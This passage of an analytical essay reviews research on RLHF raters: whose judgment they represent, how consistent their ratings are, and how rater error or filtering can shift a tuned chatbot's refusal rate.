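| Extension | People who judge as the company would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat it as error and overrule them if necessary |
| Evidence about facts | Employment lawyers, people who have faced discrimination | Would this advice help the manager discriminate? | Look for the correct answer |
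| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Would most people find this answer offensive? | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should a chatbot be allowed to give this answer? | Decide by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Suppose 60% of raters want a refusal and 40% want a neutral explanation of employment law. If the raters stand in for a company that prefers the explanation, the majority is wrong about company policy. If their answers are evidence of public opinion, the split is the finding, and the company may still choose either answer. If the raters have the authority to decide, the company should refuse even if it disagrees.

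Coyne considers InstructGPT an example of extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Many projects don't make the raters' role clear. If a company just asks raters to pick the less harmful answer, one rater may guess at the company's policy, another may rely on her own values, and a third may consider what most people would think. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree, though nobody seems to have tested it.

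Coyne recommends giving people different roles for different questions. Experts should judge whether a medication dose is right, and a sample of the community should judge whether song lyrics are offensive. Companies can decide on tone themselves, since they have an interest in how their products sound. Coyne would give the public authority over political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The question of who won has a correct answer, but Coyne argues that refusing to give it raises issues of democratic legitimacy.

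A company contradicts itself if it gives raters authority but removes those who disagree with it. Coyne warns that a company may present decisions it controls as the public's so that it seems less responsible for any harm. OpenAI reviewed every proposal and could reject any of them, so its survey served as evidence about public opinion. That is a reasonable use of a survey, as long as OpenAI doesn't describe the resulting rules as the public's decision.

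### Objections to deferring to the public

The people a chatbot's answer harms may not be among those who rate it. If the manager gets useful advice, it harms the women who apply for jobs. This is a serious problem when users vote on answers to their own questions, but less so with a representative sample, where about half of the raters are women. A representative sample helps less when the people harmed belong to a small group, and doesn't help when they are children. Another OpenAI prompt asks how to use forged documents and bribes to adopt a child from Guatemala. A survey is unlikely to include that child's parents and can't include the child.

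The public may also lack expertise. Coyne's proposal deals with this by giving factual questions to people who know the answers, and *Chain of Alignment* (2024) also combines public will with expert knowledge. But some questions mix fact with judgment. Experts can establish whether a conspiracy theory is false, but not how bluntly a chatbot should correct someone who believes it. OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Model Spec on this subject. Whoever decides which part of a question goes to the experts has considerable influence over the answer.

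A third objection is that none of these samples represents everyone a chatbot serves. PRISM and OpenAI required English, and Anthropic's sample covered one country and couldn't be balanced by race. But these samples are much broader than the small pool behind Anthropic's 2022 data, and PRISM's panel test suggests that a larger, more mixed group usually chooses better, even if the group is imperfect.

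Deciding which public to ask is harder. A worldwide vote might impose rules on Americans that most of them reject, while separate national votes would still leave large minorities dissatisfied because people differ so much within each country. OpenAI suggests that it could eventually offer several defaults reflecting different values. That would work better for disagreements over tone or political opinions than for the hiring request, where the manager could choose the default that helps him.

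Finally, letting the public decide how a chatbot answers could make it unclear who is responsible when an answer causes harm. Coyne sees this as a reason to leave some decisions with developers. A developer that binds itself to a public vote still chooses the questions, recruits the voters and releases the chatbot, so it would be hard to argue that the vote relieves it of responsibility.

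## Whether ratings record stable standards

A rater who picks a refusal may have a settled view of what chatbots should answer, may have misread the question, or may have formed an opinion on the spot that she would reverse next week. All three happen, but the most striking published estimates of inconsistency include some differences that raters had good reason to make. The cause matters a great deal for refusals because a shared standard can reverse the majority preference, whereas random error only narrows the majority.

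### One rater, two scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers.

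To look for the same problem in ratings of AI, researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted two prompts as similar if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical prompts, was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. A pair was inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

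The PRISM figure is probably much too high, because participants scored answers from up to four models to each opening message. Someone who gives a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 is consistent, but the method matches ratings by prompt and seems to count this as an inconsistency. With 1,500 participants holding six conversations each, PRISM could contain up to 54,000 pairs of different answers to the same opening message, and the researchers' count covers 43,933 pairs. The inconsistency rate also hardly changed with prompt similarity, from 54.0% when they included loosely similar prompts to 54.8% when they required identical ones, as one would expect if the answers caused most of the differences in scores.

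In a stricter comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for cases in which a rater had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers didn't analyze the repeats that raters scored alike. More than half involved small talk or factual questions, which reveal little about refusals.

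In a more relevant case, a user in a conversation about slavery asked whether the model wanted to change the topic, and it agreed. The same rater scored this answer 90 one time and 59 another, perhaps seeing tact the first time and evasion the second. The researchers call this a constructed preference, one that a person assembles from whatever considerations come to mind.

### When similar prompts deserve different scores

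The PluriHarms figure has a different problem because two similar prompts in the dataset may differ in harm by design. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and they kept at most two versions of any one prompt in the final 150.

Only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough for the test, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of them equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to score one prompt higher. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps on its students. Across all seven pairs, a rater's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 cases. In 106 of these (44%), the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered worse.

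The three equivalent pairs are better evidence of instability.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

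Even here, some raters may have had a reason to score the two versions differently. One version of the app question asks how a security researcher would find flaws "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "detailed steps". A request for steps counts as a relevant difference on Lyu and Rahmani's form for labeling prompts. The rater who gave one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0 is harder to defend. The averages suggest two kinds of effect. On the app question, differences in opposite directions canceled out, as random error would. On the reactor request, the wording moved the average by 15 points, which a larger pool of raters wouldn't correct.

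### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this test. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. If the ratio of these two spreads is 1, the theme made no difference.

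They then drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 prompts, which is 11.3% if the test covered all 150. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two tests. The filter removed half of the raters, which is many more than a careless few.

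The more consistent half also gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

The link between consistency and strictness may come partly from how consistency is measured. Suppose a strict rater scores five prompts about crime between 80 and 100, while a lenient rater scores the mildest at 10 and the worst at 95. The lenient rater's scores vary more within the theme, so this rater looks less consistent, even if every score reflects careful judgment of each prompt. The prompts vary in harmfulness by design, so a good rater's scores should vary too. Filtering on this measure could remove raters who judge case by case. It wouldn't obviously exclude a demographic group, since age, politics, education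 and ethnicity predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

### Asking the same people again

Studies rarely ask annotators to judge the same answers twice, but two recent projects do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had first rated an answer only slightly better.

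That is a lot of switching. If everyone had a settled preference and recorded the opposite by mistake with probability e, the chance of giving the same answer twice would be

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

A self-agreement of 68% corresponds to an error rate of roughly 20%. The conversion is inexact because the form also offered a tie. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so people may sometimes agree with themselves no more often than with a colleague, although the tasks were very different.

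Raters were much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Yet different raters agreed poorly on whether two answers had a similar meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329. Carelessness is a weak explanation for that disagreement, because careless raters' own scores should also vary when they repeat the task. But judging similarity may be easier to repeat than choosing a favorite.

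Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge the same answers in two ways. Thirty-three graduate students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better answer in each pair. The 720 pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, split equally between its helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Two students judged each pair, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

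| Comparison | Weighted kappa for the preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing between answers | 0.40 |
| Two students, both scoring answers separately | 0.38 |
| One student, choosing and scoring | 0.50 |

A student's two sets of judgments matched each other only a little better than judgments from two different students did. Part of the variation therefore comes from the task or the occasion rather than from lasting differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't repeat either task unchanged, so they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the occasion.

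The answers themselves seem to explain less. Most pairs that caused severe disagreement in one task didn't in the other, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means the same pairs. The researchers conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous regardless of the task. That conclusion may be too strong, because with only two students per pair, which pairs show a big gap depends largely on chance.

### Psychiatrists who applied different standards

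Some raters disagree because they consistently apply different rules. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using detailed written descriptions of every score.

The raters still agreed poorly. Their intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. Average disagreement was 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 on answers about ADHD.

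The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored 4. In an interview, C explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Psychiatrist B cared more about whether users would keep seeking help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat.

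C's scores are too regular to result from inattention, and C's rule explains them. A chatbot tuned to C's standard would probably add a disclaimer to every answer, while one tuned to B's might avoid anything that sounded like a form letter. The average of their scores doesn't represent either standard.

The evidence that all the disagreement was principled is weaker. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after they had finished, and nobody rated an answer twice. C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales. In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw very little danger. Yet they cite these scores as evidence that C saw the answers as both inadequate and dangerous.

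The disagreement might also shrink if raters compared answers instead of scoring them. If C gives two answers a 2 and A gives both a 4, neither rater prefers one answer to the other. Their standards would lead them to opposite choices only on some pairs, such as a warm answer without a disclaimer and a cooler answer with one.

### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions, on subjects such as religion, language and work. For 79% of the questions, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted answer would discard the other acceptable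 ones.

In one case, the user asked how to take a local proverb. All three participants accepted practical advice about the culture, and two also accepted an answer that treated the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. The study opens with the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which added Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. A rater can therefore prefer one date without considering the other wrong.

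The 79% isn't good evidence of such shared standards, though. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had more than one answer with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, because they show that at least some of the discarded answers made sense to the people who accepted them.

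The method would be useful for studying refusals. Some raters who choose a list of shoplifting methods over a refusal would also accept the refusal, while others would find it insulting. An ordinary preference pair records the same vote for both groups.

### Error, standards and the refusal rate

Suppose a share q of raters prefers that the chatbot refuse the shopkeeper's question, and each vote goes the wrong way with probability e. The share of votes for refusal is then

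p = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

which is always closer to one half than q is. If 60% prefer the refusal and one vote in five is wrong, the refusal gets 56% of the votes. It keeps its majority as long as e is below one half and there are enough votes. The table applies the earlier formula for the tuned policy, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that refuses half the time.

| How raters vote, if 60% at first prefer the refusal | Votes for refusal | Refusal rate after tuning |
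|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes as they prefer | 60% | 98% |
| One vote in five is wrong at random | 56% | 92% |
| One vote in five goes to the longer answer, whatever it says | 48% | 31% |
| New instructions move a third of the refusal's supporters to the list | 40% | 2% |

Random error makes little difference here because training exaggerates whatever majority remains. Inattention does more harm when it consistently favors one kind of answer. Hurried raters who pick the longer answer favor the list over a brief refusal, and enough of them can reverse the majority preference.

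Filtering raters can do as much damage as the errors it is meant to remove. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer the refusal, 50 prefer the list and 10 choose at random. The refusal gets 45% of the votes, and the tuned chatbot refuses 12% of the time. Removing the ten random raters lowers this to 10%. But if the filter also removes 20 of the list's supporters, because they judge case by case and their scores vary more, the refusal gets 57% of the remaining votes and the chatbot refuses 95% of the time.

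Filters that compare raters with each other are even riskier for raters with minority views. The vendor behind HelpSteer2 removed the work of raters who often disagreed with the others, which would exclude someone with an unusual but consistent view of refusals. Checking whether raters agree with themselves would keep that person.

### A test with repeated questions

To separate these causes, researchers could show raters pairs that each contain an answer and a refusal, for both harmless and harmful prompts, and repeat some pairs several days later. Some repeats would be unchanged, some would swap the order of the two responses, and some would reword the prompt. The researchers could also include a few easy pairs, such as a helpful answer and gibberish, and let raters mark both responses as acceptable. Partway through, they would give new instructions to a randomly chosen half of the raters.

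| What the rater does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gets easy pairs wrong | Inattention |
| Gets easy pairs right but reverses on difficult ones | No settled opinion |
| Reverses only when the answers swap places | Habit of picking the first or second answer |
| Reverses only when the prompt is reworded | Sensitivity to wording |
| Repeats the same choices but disagrees with others | Personal standard |
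| Changes along with others who got the new instructions | Standard set by the instructions |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals fairly. A rater whose long-run self-agreement is 80% has about a 9% chance of scoring 65% or lower on 20 repeats. The results are more reliable as an estimate for the whole pool. If mistakes are random and equally common on both sides, a pool with 56% of votes for refusal and 68% self-agreement has an error rate of 20% and an underlying preference for refusal of 60%.

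Repeated ratings can't show what a rater means by a word. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check and still disagree with someone who takes it to mean "supportive". Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, which would have revealed C's rule about disclaimers.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model. To find out how filtering affects refusals, researchers would have to tune otherwise identical chatbots on votes from all raters, from attentive raters only, and from those left after removing the same number of raters at random. Without the random removal, they couldn't separate the effect of better ratings from the effect of fewer ratings.
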